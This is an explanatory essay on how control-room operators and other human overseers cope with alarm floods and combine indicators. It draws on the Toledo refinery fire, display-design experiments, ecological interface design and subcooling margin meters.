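An overseer may have only a few seconds for each alarm. On 20 September 2022, naphtha, a flammable liquid, escaped and caught fire at a refinery in Oregon, Ohio, killing two brothers who worked there. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) counts 3,712 alarms at one control-room position in the 12 hours before the fire, or about five a minute. A common rule of thumb defines an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and the position received ten or more in all but two of the ten-minute periods from 7 a.m. onwards.

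At 5:41 p.m., with one vessel overfilling, an operator opened a valve that sent naphtha to the refinery's coker gas plant. The liquid filled a tower there and overflowed into a drum meant for fuel gas. The drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10, but nobody radioed the workers outside until 6:17, just after a second alarm signalled an even higher level. From 6:10 through 6:17, the operators received 55 alarms.

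Finding the source of the liquid required combining several indicators. The level alarms showed that the drum was filling. Another alarm signalled high flow from the coker gas plant to the drum, through a line that normally held only gas. Together with the opening of the valve at 5:41, these alarms indicated where the naphtha was coming from. The Board found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on the flow alarm, and the valve stayed open until 7:04, 18 minutes after the fire began.

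The flow alarm sounded more often than any other in the last 75 minutes, including 22 times in one minute at 6:30. Those 22 soundings came from one measurement hovering around its limit, so they gave the operators hardly more information than one sounding would have, but they added to the operators' load. Six of the 203 alarms active during those 75 minutes produced nearly half of the 765 soundings.

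The operators also had to remember alarms that they could no longer see. As the tower filled, one of them temporarily shelved the tower's two high-level alarms, which removed them from the active list. The refinery allowed operators to shelve some alarms for up to 12 hours. Shelving helps someone who already knows about a problem, but an alarm's absence from the list then means that the level is normal only if nobody has shelved it. The Board does not say that shelving caused the operators to overlook the tower, but shelving removed a reminder that the tower was filling, which was the link between the open valve and the filling drum.

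The Board concluded that the flood of alarms contributed to the accident by overwhelming and distracting the operators. One operator told investigators that he had felt "very overwhelmed" as the alarms came in. But the flood came from a severe disturbance that had lasted all day and would have been difficult to control even with few alarms.

Monthly averages had given little warning. The industry standard recommends that an alarm system be in flood less than about 1% of the time, measured over at least 30 days. That is about seven hours a month, so a refinery could meet the target even if one operator faced a flood for nearly a whole shift. The Board recommended adding targets for individual floods, including their length and peak rate.

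### Predicting who will respond correctly

Researchers can use a simulator to keep the disturbance the same while changing the alarms. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with one of four kinds of support. The analysis covered 87 of them. In the hardest of three scenarios, a cooling fault set off an alarm flood, and for 18 minutes participants had to keep the reactor from overheating.

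The researchers fitted two statistical models to the results. Both indicate that this scenario was hard, but their estimates of how much each kind of support helped differ.

| Support | Chance of success in the flood, Bayesian network | Chance of success in the flood, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Unsorted alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| Sorted alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
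| Sorted alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| The same, with advice from an AI system | 31% | 45% |

The logistic regression appears to treat the four kinds of support as steps on a single scale, so it tends to show steady improvement from one to the next, and the direct comparisons are more reliable. Error rates in the flood scenario were significantly lower with sorted than with unsorted alarms (p = 0.034), but neither on-screen procedures nor AI advice made a significant further difference. Sorting had no clear effect on errors in the two scenarios without a flood. The plant triggered a similar number of alarms in the flood with and without sorting, so sorting probably helped by making the critical ones easier to pick out.

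Amazu and colleagues also tried to use the simulator's records to predict which participants would fail. The better model classified 89.5% of cases correctly and identified 78% of the failures. Predicting success every time would have been correct in about 72% of cases. The number of alarms was the best single predictor, followed by the scenario. Reaction time, the time a participant took to switch the relevant control between automatic and manual, did not help, so a quick response was not a sign that someone had understood the problem.

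The link between alarms and failure doesn't show that alarms caused the failures, because a wrong action also sets off more alarms. The model also used totals for whole scenarios, including alarms that sounded after the decisive mistake. A control room would need a prediction early enough to help, and the model might be less accurate with only the first few minutes of data.

### Hiding alarms that don't apply

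Designers can reduce a flood of alarms in several ways, some safer than others. A deadband stops an alarm from resetting until the reading has moved well back inside its limit, and a short delay stops it from reacting to a momentary spike. Both remove repeats of the same message, so they lose little information. The Board concluded that using them more at Toledo would have made the flood more manageable, and that the operators could then have prevented or stopped the flow of naphtha into the drum.

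State-based alarming goes further by changing an alarm's limit or priority, or suppressing the alarm, depending on what the equipment is doing. In the pump example, a low-flow alarm would work only while the pump was running, and a separate alarm would sound if water flowed while the pump was off. Each alarm would then always mean the same thing, and the overseer would no longer have to combine the light with the flow reading.

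The system may suppress a needed alarm if it misidentifies the state of the equipment. If a faulty sensor shows a running pump as off, for example, the system suppresses the low-flow alarm even when a blockage makes it necessary. This error is harder to notice than a false alarm because it leaves the overseer nothing to check. At Three Mile Island, alarm logic that relied on the relief-valve light would have treated the valve as closed, as the crew did, and might have suppressed alarms that could have corrected their mistake.

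Leaving every alarm on can also hide the one that matters, as may have happened at Toledo. The simulator results allow a rough estimate of the trade-off. If sorting hid a necessary alarm one time in ten, and the operator then always failed, the chance of success in the flood would fall from 52% to 47% by one model's estimate and from 38% to 34% by the other's. These are still higher than the estimates for unsorted alarms, 22% and 31% respectively. But the results come from a single scenario with student operators, and the calculation treats all failures as equally serious. Suppressing an alarm that guards against a rare disaster could still be a bad choice.

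The refinery's new owner adopted a policy in 2023 that allows alarms to be suppressed after a major event only if they are irrelevant and hiding them cannot create a hazard. The second condition is hard to guarantee, because the designer must foresee every situation in which the alarm might matter. It is easier to meet when the system measures the equipment's state directly, for example by sensing a valve's position instead of relying on the command sent to it. Where doubt remains, the system can combine related alarms into one, which the policy also permits. Operators then have fewer alarms to read but still see that something is wrong.

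## Does drawing indicators together help?

Sorting or suppressing alarms reduces the number of signals an overseer must handle. Designers can also keep all the values on the screen and make them easier to combine. They can put related values side by side, give them the same colour or build an object display, which draws several values as parts of one shape. Each corner of a polygon, for example, might stand for one measurement and move outwards as the measurement rises. Psychologists have tested such displays since the early 1980s and have disagreed about what makes them work.

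### Two accounts of what makes a display work

Christopher Wickens, Melody Carswell and others at the University of Illinois proposed the proximity compatibility principle. As Andre and Wickens explain it, values that people must combine should appear close together, and values that people must read separately should appear further apart. Values can be close by being near each other on the screen, having the same colour, using the same format (two dials instead of a dial and a number) or belonging to one object. For example, an aircraft's attitude indicator shows both pitch (nose up or down) and bank with a single moving horizon line, because pilots need both to make a level turn.

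The principle predicts a trade-off. Whatever ties values together should make integration tasks easier and focused tasks harder.

Penelope Sanderson, John Flach, Kevin Bennett and their colleagues offered a different explanation, based on emergent features. Stupina (2010), in *Perceptual Organization in Vision*, describes these as features that come from how parts are arranged, that no single part has, and that people process at least as quickly as the parts. Parallelism, for example, requires at least two lines. On this account, joining values into a shape helps only if some visible feature of the shape changes with the relation the overseer has to judge. Separate bars can also have such a feature.

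The two accounts often make the same prediction. Wickens weights an indicator by its diagnosticity multiplied by its reliability, which is also the area of a rectangle with those two values as its sides. An overseer can therefore compare two indicators by the sizes of their rectangles instead of doing two multiplications. Both accounts predict that people will do better with the rectangle than with a pair of bars, one because the two values belong to a single object and the other because the area equals the product. To tell the accounts apart, researchers need a display that combines the values in one object without creating a useful feature such as area, or one that keeps the values separate but still has a useful feature.

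### Three bars and a straight line

Suppose that two equal streams of water, A and B, mix in a tank, so the mixture's temperature should be the average of theirs. A display shows the three temperatures as evenly spaced bars, with the mixture's bar between those of the two streams.

| Situation | Stream A | Mixture | Stream B | Tops of the bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 40 °C | 50 °C | 60 °C | Straight line |
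| Normal, with different streams | 30 °C | 55 °C | 80 °C | Straight, but steeper |
| Stream A at half flow | 40 °C | 53.3 °C | 60 °C | Bent upwards in the middle |
| Stream A at half flow, equal temperatures | 50 °C | 50 °C | 50 °C | Straight line |

When the process is normal, the tops of the bars lie on a straight line whatever the temperatures of the streams. If a blockage halves the flow of stream A, the mixture contains twice as much B as A, and its temperature is (40 + 2 × 60) / 3 = 53.3 °C. The middle bar rises 3.3 degrees above the line, so the overseer can see the fault without calculating an average.

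The last row shows a limit of this display. If stream A supplies a share *w* of the water, the height of the bend is:

(*w* − ½) × (A − B)

When the streams have the same temperature, even a complete blockage leaves the line straight. A bend also doesn't show what caused it. If the thermometer on stream A sticks at 40 °C while the water warms to 50 °C, the mixture rises to 55 °C and the middle bar stands five degrees above the line, although both flows are normal. To tell a blockage from a bad thermometer, the overseer needs the individual values and probably some other evidence.

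The feature depends on the order of the bars. If the mixture is on the right instead of in the middle, the normal values are 40, 60 and 50, and the tops form a zigzag with or without the fault. The proximity compatibility principle gives no reason to prefer one order over another, because the bars are equally close together and have the same format in both cases. The emergent-features account gives a clear reason to put the mixture in the middle.

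A triangle would not help much either. Each temperature would set the length of one of three evenly spaced spokes, with lines joining their ends. The two normal cases with unequal streams would give triangles of different shapes, with areas of about 3,200 and 3,660 square units. The blockage would give a triangle with an area between these, about 3,350, so size would not show whether a triangle is normal, and shape would not obviously show it either.

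A similar arrangement of bars could show the pump light and the flow reading. One bar would be tall when the pump is on and short when it is off, and the flow bar next to it would be tall for normal flow and short for low flow. The tops would be level in both healthy cases and uneven in both faults. An overseer could then separate the healthy cases from the faults by checking whether the tops are level, even though no weighted sum of the two indicators can separate them.

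### Matching formats

Boles and Wickens (1983), in *A Comparison of Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Display Formats*, tested whether two values are easier to combine when they have the same format. They showed two numbers for 150 milliseconds, each as a bar or a written word such as "seven", so the formats either matched or differed. The table gives response times from the second of two experiments, which had 24 students, eight on each task.

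| Task | Different formats | Matching formats |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether one number is at least five, then whether the other is odd | 737 ms | 827 ms |
| Judge whether the sum is at least ten | 820 ms | 824 ms |
| Judge whether either number is at least five | 666 ms | 619 ms |

The times in the top row are for the first of the two answers. As the principle predicts, matching formats slowed people down when they had to make separate judgements. When a single answer depended on both numbers, matching formats sped people up in the either-number task but made no difference in the addition task, although addition seems to require more combining. Boles and Wickens found this somewhat surprising and suggest that people may have read the numbers one at a time before adding them, or used different methods for different displays, such as mentally stacking one bar on top of the other.

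The choice of format seems to have mattered more than whether the formats matched. In the first experiment, which used the same kinds of display, people making separate judgements averaged 660 milliseconds with matching formats and were 145 milliseconds faster with two bars than with two words. Two bars therefore took about 590 milliseconds and two words about 730, while a bar and a word took 691. Two bars were faster than a mixed pair even for separate judgements, where mixing was supposed to help. But the words ran vertically, which is unfamiliar, and the bars had a reference line exactly at five, so this comparison probably exaggerates the general advantage of bars.

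### Colour, distance and clutter

Andre and Wickens tested colour and distance with the stall task. Students with no flying experience saw dials for airspeed, bank and flaps for 1.5 seconds, in most cases with two irrelevant dials alongside. They learned what to report only afterwards. About three-quarters of the time they had to report the danger of a stall, and otherwise the value of one dial.

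| Comparison | People | Judging stall danger | Recalling one dial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate colours or a single colour for all five dials | 9 | Slower with separate colours | Separate colours helped with bank and flaps but not with airspeed |
| One colour for the three relevant dials or a single colour for all five | 8 | No significant difference | Less accurate when the relevant dials shared a colour |
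| One shared colour or separate colours, with no irrelevant dials | 10 | No significant difference | More accurate with separate colours |

Airspeed was the exception in the first experiment because it had the same white colour as the irrelevant dials. People took longer to recall it and made larger errors.

Andre and Wickens conclude that colour follows the proximity compatibility principle, but their evidence is much stronger for focused tasks than for integration tasks. The only significant effect on judgements of stall danger was that separate colours slowed them. A shared colour improved accuracy slightly in the other two experiments, but with so few participants the improvement could have been due to chance.

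The effect of distance did not follow the principle. The three relevant dials were close together, far apart or in between, and people did best when they were furthest apart. They did worst at the middle distance, on both kinds of task. Andre and Wickens traced this to the irrelevant dials, which were on average 11.3 centimetres from the relevant ones in the widest layout, 9.5 in the closest and 7.7 in the middle one. People made more errors the nearer the irrelevant dials were. Three layouts are too few to establish an exact relation, but the effect of distance disappeared when the researchers removed the irrelevant dials, which supports their explanation.

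Other studies from the same laboratory also found little benefit from placing relevant values near each other. Wickens (1990), in *The Integration of Complex Information from Auditory and Visual Channels Under Stress*, concludes that the main use of space is to separate relevant from irrelevant material. In the bar-graph experiment by Boger and Franconeri, however, people missed an unlikely relation far more often when the two critical bars were apart. Those participants had to find an interesting comparison themselves, with other bars in between, whereas Andre and Wickens told theirs which dials mattered. Position may therefore affect which values people think to compare more than how well they compare them.

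### Polygons, triangles and rectangles

Drawing values as one object had stronger effects. In *The Limits of Multiple Resource Theory in Display Formatting*, Wickens, Boles and colleagues had eight students watch two simulated systems, each with two inputs that determined an output. Sometimes the relation between inputs and output gradually changed, and the students had to detect which system had failed. They eventually noticed nearly every failure, so the researchers compared how long they took to notice.

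| Relation between inputs and output | Bar graphs | Polygon |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 5.1 seconds | 3.9 seconds |
| Product | 4.4 seconds | 3.0 seconds |

The polygon cut detection times by about a quarter for sums and a third for products. Both displays were the same size and moved by the same amount, so people weren't faster simply because the polygon was easier to scan or more eye-catching. *Stimulus Integrality in Displays of System Input-Output Relationships* (Carswell and Wickens, 1984) used a similar task to compare a triangle with bar graphs, testing 24 people over three two-hour sessions. Wickens later listed his work with Carswell among studies that had shown a fairly consistent advantage for object displays.

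His laboratory also got less favourable results. Wickens describes several of them in his 1991 account of the group's research.

| Task | Object display | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find abnormal heat flow in one of five chambers | Pentagon or schematic face | Bars were best |
| Average five changing values | Pentagon | Pentagon was clearly better than bars |
| Combine an indicator's diagnosticity and reliability | Rectangle | Rectangle was better than bars |
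| Predict a value from three cues | Triangle | No difference from bars |
| Predict a value when one of the three cues is irrelevant | Triangle | Bars were better |

Wickens attributes this pattern to the amount of integration each task required, which was high for averaging and low for identifying the faulty chamber. Consistent with this, the bars' advantage over the pentagon was smaller when people only had to notice that something was wrong than when they had to identify the chamber. But a further study, designed to explain the bars' advantage in the chamber task, found that people did better with bars whether a failure involved one variable or several. Wickens described the issue as unresolved.

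Emergent features could also explain much of the table. A pentagon generally grows as the average of its five values rises, and a rectangle's area is exactly the product of its sides. A pentagon's outline has no feature that simple to show that one chamber is losing heat abnormally. But this explanation came after the results were known, and almost any shape has some feature that could account for a success.

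A better test compares two objects, only one of which has a useful feature. Zhang did this in a 1989 doctoral study that Wickens summarises in his 1990 review. In a simulated flight, people used two values to judge a possible threat while also doing a visual search. One object was a rectangle whose height and width showed the values. The other was a single bar that showed one value by its height and the other by its colour. A third display used two separate bars.

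| Display | Combining the two values | Reading one value |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | Fastest | Slowest |
| Two separate bars | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| Coloured bar | Slowest | Fastest |

People made the combined judgement more slowly with the coloured bar than with the two separate bars, so putting both indicators in one object isn't enough to help. A height and a width form a new visible feature, which a colour and a height don't. The displays differed mainly in speed and hardly in accuracy, and the gap between them also depended on how busy people were with the search. The result is still strong evidence against a simple version of the principle because it came from the laboratory that proposed the principle. Wickens drew a similar lesson and distinguished objects made from similar dimensions, such as two lengths, from those made from different ones.

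### When separate bars beat an object

In two studies reported in *Object vs Separate Displays for Process Failure Detection*, Buttigieg, Sanderson and Flach (1988) compared a graph of separate bars with a triangle like the one that had done well in earlier research. The bar graph had a strong emergent feature that matched the relation people had to monitor, as the straight line does in the mixing example. People performed the integration task better with the bars than with the triangle.

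*Object Displays Do Not Always Support Better Integrated Task Performance* (Sanderson, Flach and colleagues, 1989), a journal article published the following year, also reports two studies in which people performed better with the bar graph. These are probably the same two studies, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The article adds that the group could neither replicate nor generalise the earlier advantage for object displays. People may have performed better with the polygon in the Illinois experiments partly because the bar graphs there had weaker features.

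Bennett and Flach later returned to the question with four displays. Holt, Bennett and Flach (2015), in *Emergent Features and Perceptual Objects*, measured how accurately and quickly people identified the state of a system. The displays ranked as follows, from best to worst:

1. A configural coordinate display, which the researchers designed to make the system's state directly visible
2. A bar graph
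3. Letters and numbers
4. A polar graphic, which draws the values as a polygon

The polygon came last, behind even plain numbers, although it was the display that joined the values into one object. Holt and colleagues regard this ranking as consistent with an explanation based on emergent features, and inconsistent with the idea that joining values into an object helps in itself. The ranking of the three older displays is the more convincing evidence, because the winner was the researchers' own design and its success may be partly due to details other than the principle behind it. They also found limitations in their design and proposed a redesign.

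Evidence from outside both groups supports the same conclusion. In *The effect of emergent features on judgments of quantity* (Peebles, 2008), people combined several values into an overall comparison using bar graphs, line graphs or kiviat charts (polygons with one spoke for each value), and did worst with the kiviat charts. Their responses suggested that they sometimes judged the polygon as a whole and sometimes read its values one by one, depending on its shape. The study's wide range of values produced many different shapes. A polygon may work better when its normal shape hardly changes, because the overseer can then learn to recognise it.

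Object displays are not always worse. The rectangle did well, and Haarbauer (2001) found an advantage for a combined display in tasks based on medical diagnosis. But an outline around the values is neither necessary for good performance, as the bar graphs show, nor enough to ensure it, as the coloured bar and the polar graphic show. Only part of the proximity compatibility principle holds up. The best display does depend on the task, separate colours can slow down an integration task, and irrelevant values should be kept away from relevant ones.

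### A well-matched feature that did not help

The emergent-features account has also clearly failed in one test. Sanderson, Haskell and Flach (1992), in *The Complex Role of Perceptual Organization in Visual Display Design Theory*, compared three displays for detecting failures in a changing system. One had features that matched the relation people needed to monitor, and the researchers expected people to perform best with it. In the first experiment, people's speed and accuracy did not differ between the displays.

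One possible explanation was that people hadn't worked out what the feature meant. In the mixing example, someone who didn't know that a straight line means a correct average might see only three bars going up and down. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, explaining the feature and advising people how to use it. This time people were faster with some displays than with others, but they were not fastest with the one that had the well-matched feature.

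Sanderson and colleagues concluded that people had also visually grouped the display in other ways, which overpowered the intended effect. In the mixing example, this could happen when the streams change from 40 and 60 °C to 30 and 80 °C. The difference between the outer bars grows from 20 to 50 degrees, and the line becomes much steeper. This change is harmless but far more visible than the 3.3-degree bend that signals a blockage. An overseer who knows the rule could still find the tilt distracting.

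A feature that tracks the right relation between indicators is a good reason to try a display, but it doesn't guarantee that the display will work. The feature must also stand out from everything else that changes on the screen, and designers can't yet predict this reliably from the geometry. The account is more helpful for explaining why a shape without a useful feature fails than for choosing between displays that each have one. Designers would need to test the candidates on the actual task, with realistic changes in the normal values, before relying on any of them.

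### Must single values become harder to read?

The proximity compatibility principle predicts that any display that improves performance on integration tasks will worsen it on focused ones. Several of the experiments found this trade-off. Zhang's rectangle was best for combining two values and worst for reading one. Wickens also summarises further research on the stall task, in which he and Andre drew airspeed, bank and flap setting as a single object in one colour. Compared with bar graphs, this object improved judgements of stall danger but made individual values harder to recall.

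How much combining indicators hindered reading a single value varied with the design. The rectangle for diagnosticity and reliability lost its advantage over bars when people needed only one of the two values, but Wickens does not report that it became worse than bars. Carswell and Wickens tested 13 ways of drawing two values together and found none in which the values were integral, meaning that people cannot attend to one without the other affecting their judgement. Some of the formats did, however, combine the values into visible patterns.

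Andre and Wickens also tried giving each part of the stall object its own colour. People could then accurately judge stall danger and recall single values, which suggests that colour can mark the parts of a shape without destroying its overall feature. But they took longer to answer. The extra time could matter to a pilot near a stall, though it might not matter to someone studying a slow chemical process.

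People can misread separate bars too. When Peebles asked people to compare individual values, visible features of all three kinds of chart, including the bar graph, distorted their judgements. Each distortion resembled a familiar visual illusion. An emergent feature can therefore interfere with a focused task even when the designer didn't intend it.

Drawing indicators together often makes single values somewhat harder to read, but the evidence doesn't show that this is unavoidable. Bars whose tops show how the values relate are a promising way to limit the problem, because each value keeps its own bar and baseline. In the mixing example, an overseer could notice the bend in the bar tops and then read the three temperatures from the same display to start looking for the cause.

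## When should the machine do the combining?

When the mixing tank is shown as bars, the operator still has to look for the bend. A computer could instead average the temperatures of the two streams and show how far the mixture is from that average. A blockage that halves the flow of stream A looks different in each of three designs.

| Design | What the overseer sees | What the overseer must do |
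|---|---|---|
| Separate raw values | Streams at 40 and 60 °C, mixture at 53.3 °C | Average the streams and compare the result with the mixture |
| Display of the relation | Three bars with a bend in the middle | Notice the bend |
| Derived indicator | +3.3 °C | Read the number |

The derived indicator takes the least work to read but depends entirely on the designer's formula, which assumes equal flows. If the operators deliberately sent twice as much water through stream B, the indicator would show +3.3 °C even though nothing was wrong. The bars would bend too, but an operator who could see all three temperatures could check them against the new flows.

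### Ecological interface design

Ecological interface design is a way to design displays that show a system's physical and functional constraints. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed it around 1990, mainly to help operators deal with faults that nobody had foreseen. Water and heat don't vanish when something breaks, so a display that tracks them can reveal a leak that isn't in any manual.

The standard test of the method is a simulated water-heating process called DURESS (Dual Reservoir System Simulation). Pumps send cold water through a set of valves into two heated tanks. The operator has to supply water from each tank at the required rate and temperature. The physical display shows the equipment, such as the settings of the pumps, valves and heaters, and the state of the tanks. The functional display adds the flows of water and heat, and compares what enters each tank with what leaves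 it:

change in stored water = water in − water out

change in stored heat = heat in the incoming water + heat from the heater − heat in the outgoing water

Suppose a tank receives six litres of water a minute at 10 °C and supplies the same amount at 40 °C. Six litres a minute is 0.1 kilograms a second, and warming a kilogram of water by one degree takes 4.19 kilojoules. To keep the tank's temperature steady, the heater must therefore supply 0.1 × 4.19 × 30 ≈ 12.6 kilowatts.

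| Fault | Physical display | What the balances add |
|---|---|---|
| The tank leaks one litre a minute | Settings unchanged, level falling | Measured inflow equals measured outflow, so the level should be steady |
| The heater supplies only 10 kilowatts | Settings unchanged, temperature falling towards 34 °C | Less heat is entering the tank than leaving it |

With the physical display alone, an operator who sees the level fall must estimate the flows from the valve settings before suspecting a leak. The same kind of material balance could have warned the operators at Texas City.

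### Experiments with the simulated process

*Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design* (Vicente, 1991) compared the physical display with one that also showed the functions. Novices and people with theoretical expertise in heat and fluid flow watched the process run through normal, fault and random events, diagnosed what was happening and then tried to recall the state of the system.

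The recall test came from research on expertise. Chess masters remember the positions of pieces from real games far better than beginners do, but lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed randomly. If a display lets experts use what they know about a process, they should remember meaningful events better than random ones. Vicente concluded that the findings as a whole favoured the functional display, because it matched the experts' mental model better. But the participants only watched the process, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have controlled it.

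*Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* describes a later experiment in which people ran the process over six months. They started it up, adjusted it, shut it down and dealt with routine and unusual faults. One group used an ecological display and the other a more traditional one based on a piping diagram. Overall, the ecological group detected faults faster, diagnosed them more accurately and corrected them sooner. The size of the advantage is uncertain because there were only six participants and the differences between individuals were large.

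In both experiments, the functional display drew the balances as graphics and also contained information that the physical display lacked. Some of the benefit may have come from knowing the flows rather than from the graphics, in which case adding a few ordinary flow meters to the physical display would have helped too.

### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) tested the method with six licensed crews from a nuclear plant, using a full simulator of the crews' own type of reactor. The new displays covered only the turbine side of the plant, so the results concern the six operators responsible for that side.

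The researchers compared three kinds of display. The traditional one was a computer version of the plant's original wall panels, and the advanced one added graphics and small trend charts. The ecological one followed Vicente and Rasmussen's method. Each crew worked through six scenarios, three with faults that plant procedures could resolve and three with unfamiliar faults that the procedures could not resolve. An expert observed the operators and gave them points for taking actions that specialists had agreed on beforehand.

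| Type of fault | Before the first alarm | After the first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by procedures | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Unfamiliar | Ecological display best | No clear difference |

Average scores across all four situations did not differ significantly between the three displays (p = 0.41). The advantage in one situation appeared as an interaction between display, type of fault and phase (p = 0.02), which accounted for 12% of the variation in scores. Lau and colleagues had expected the ecological display to help most with unfamiliar faults, and it did before the first alarm. The theory also predicted an advantage while operators were dealing with those faults, but Lau and colleagues found none.

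One possible reason is that all three conditions had the same alarm displays, so every operator had the same starting point once an alarm sounded. The ecological display may therefore have helped mainly when operators had to notice for themselves that something was wrong.

The evidence is thin, because each combination of display, fault type and phase had only six scores. The expert also scored the operators live, so could presumably see which display they were using. But the operators had only about seven hours of training on the new displays, and the traditional ones resembled the panels at their own plant, so longer practice might have increased the ecological display's advantage.

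Other results with professional operators are also mixed. Lau and colleagues report that Jamieson's earlier test in a petrochemical simulator confirmed many of the laboratory findings. In a short review, Anokhin (2017) cites a study in which ecological displays improved nuclear operators' awareness of the situation only when no procedure applied. That study used the same six crews, so it is a second measure of their performance rather than a separate test of the displays. Anokhin also cites later work by Carrasco and colleagues in which ecological displays improved performance on control tasks.

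### The margin to boiling

A derived indicator goes further and shows the operator the result of the calculation. The best-known example followed the Three Mile Island accident, in which no display showed the crew how close the water was to boiling. NRC staff later said the operators had enough information to know the core was overheating, if they had recognized what it meant.

The NRC told plants in July 1979 to schedule the installation of a subcooling meter, according to its *Status Summary TMI Action Plan II.F.2* (1982). The meter shows the saturation margin, which is the water's boiling point at the current pressure minus its temperature. *Design and Qualification of a Microprocessor Subcooled Margin Monitor* (Caruso and Daigle, 1981) describes one version, in which a small computer continuously calculates the margin from the temperature and pressure and shows it on a digital display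 on the main control panel.

Suppose that the water is at 580 °F. Standard steam tables give the boiling point at each pressure.

| Absolute pressure | Boiling point | Water temperature | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,200 psi | 649 °F | 580 °F | 69 °F |
| 1,500 psi | 596 °F | 580 °F | 16 °F |
| 1,300 psi | 577 °F | 580 °F | −3 °F |

The top row is close to the normal pressure at Three Mile Island. (Steam tables use absolute pressure, which is about 15 psi higher than the reading on an ordinary gauge.) As the pressure falls, the margin shrinks even though the temperature stays the same. At 1,300 psi, 580 °F is above the boiling point, so some of the water boils. The meter looks up the boiling point and subtracts the water temperature, so the operator only has to read the margin.

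### What a single number hides

At an advisory committee meeting, Larry Phillips of the NRC staff explained that a saturation meter alone could mislead operators because the same margin can have different causes (NRC, 1981). If the reactor cools too quickly, the water shrinks, the pressurizer drains and the margin falls to zero, although no water has escaped and the core is in no real danger of being uncovered. A leak can produce the same reading while the core is losing the water it needs. Treating overcooling as a leak could itself cause a serious disturbance, so operators needed other evidence before they acted.

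A margin of zero also doesn't show how much water is left. Boiling water stays at its boiling point, so the meter reads about zero whether a little or a lot of the water has turned to steam. The reading turns clearly negative only when the temperature sensor is in steam hotter than the boiling point, and by then the core may already be uncovered.

Changes in the inputs can also cancel each other out. With the water at 600 °F and the pressure at 2,200 psi, the margin is 49 °F. If the pressure falls to 1,500 psi while the water cools to 547 °F, the margin is still 49 °F. An operator who watched only the meter would see no change, although the pressure had fallen by 700 psi.

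Finally, a failed sensor can make the displayed margin wrong but still plausible. In the example above, if the pressure sensor stuck at 2,200 psi while the true pressure fell to 1,300, the meter would still show a comfortable 69 °F. Smaller errors matter too, and Public Service Electric & Gas analysed how errors in the pressure and temperature measurements affected the margin at its Salem nuclear plant. A given pressure error has a larger effect at low pressure, where the boiling point changes much faster with pressure. A reading that is 50 psi too high adds about 4 °F to the displayed margin at 1,500 psi, but about 19 °F at 200 psi. A sensor that is accurate enough in normal operation can therefore be misleading after a large loss of pressure.

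Regulators dealt with these gaps by asking for more instruments. GPUN's *Inadequate Core Cooling Instrumentation* (1983) describes a system at Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor that paired the margin monitor with thermometers at the top of the core. The monitor showed when the water was reaching its boiling point, and the thermometers helped establish whether the core was overheating. The NRC also wanted plants to measure the water level in the reactor vessel. Some plant owners objected that they couldn't think of a use for the information, and the agency's advisory committee complained that nobody had clearly defined how operators would use it.

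The level instruments were themselves conditional indicators. Westinghouse's proposed instrument inferred the level from pressure differences, which also depend on whether the coolant pumps are running. With the pumps off, operators would use one scale to read the level the water would have if all the steam bubbles rose to the top. With the pumps on, they would use another to read roughly how much of the mixture was steam. The meter had spared operators from combining one set of readings, but the level instrument that made up for its gaps required them to combine its reading with the status of the pumps.

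### When the machine's combination is wrong

Functional displays also depend on sensors and formulas. In *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators*, Reising (1999) tested what happens when sensors fail in a simulated pasteurization plant. Participants used either an ecological display or a conventional diagram with measured values in digits. The ecological display's higher-order values, such as balances, came either from dedicated sensors or from measurements taken elsewhere in the process.

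Sensor failures did not worsen steady control with either display. The higher-order values seemed to help diagnosis when they came from dedicated sensors, but diagnosis was worse when the machine derived them from distant measurements. Even then, the ecological display helped people detect problems and reason about them in general, but they were less accurate at identifying the cause. On average, neither display was better for diagnosis or control.

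The DURESS leak shows why a sensor's distance from what it measures matters. If the pipe from the pump to the tank leaks and the machine measures the tank's inflow at the pump, the display shows more water entering the tank than actually enters. The operator sees a balance that doesn't add up and may look for a hole in the tank. A sensor at the tank's inlet would show the low inflow and lead the operator to check the pipe.

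One remedy is to let the operator trace a combined value back to its inputs. *Ecological Interface Design* reports an experiment in which 16 people had to diagnose sensor failures in simulated air traffic control. They used a diagram that combined the traffic data to show which speeds and headings would keep an aircraft clear of the others. In one version, explicit links connected the zones in the diagram to the aircraft on the radar screen. According to a summary of a closely related 2017 paper by Borst and colleagues, *Ecological Interface Design for Fault Diagnosis of Automated Advice in ATC*, these links significantly improved fault detection and diagnosis when the traffic was complex. A controller who can see the links has a reason to suspect the data when a zone lies where no aircraft could cause it.

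### Showing the state or recommending an action

A machine that combines indicators can report only the result or also recommend an action. A status display might show "ice on the tail", while a command display might show "raise flaps, reduce power". The difference matters with ice because wing and tail stalls require nearly opposite responses, so advice that is right for one can make the other worse.

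Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, compared the two kinds of display with 27 pilots in a flight simulator. One group had a status display, one had a command display, and one had neither. Each pilot flew 20 approaches with icing, and the system was sometimes wrong.

Pilots with a status or command display handled icing better than pilots with neither when the information was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate. Inaccurate information did the most harm with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the system is perfectly reliable.

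Perfect reliability is a stricter condition than the comparison needs if all errors are equally serious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pilots respond correctly to the two displays at these rates:

| Display | When the system is right | When the system is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Status | 95% | 60% |
| Command | 97% | 30% |

The command display gains two percentage points when the system is right and loses 30 when it is wrong. It therefore gives better results overall if the system is wrong less than about 6% of the time (2 / (2 + 30)). The threshold falls if following wrong advice is worse than making an ordinary mistake. It rises if the pilot has too little time to work out the right response from the status.

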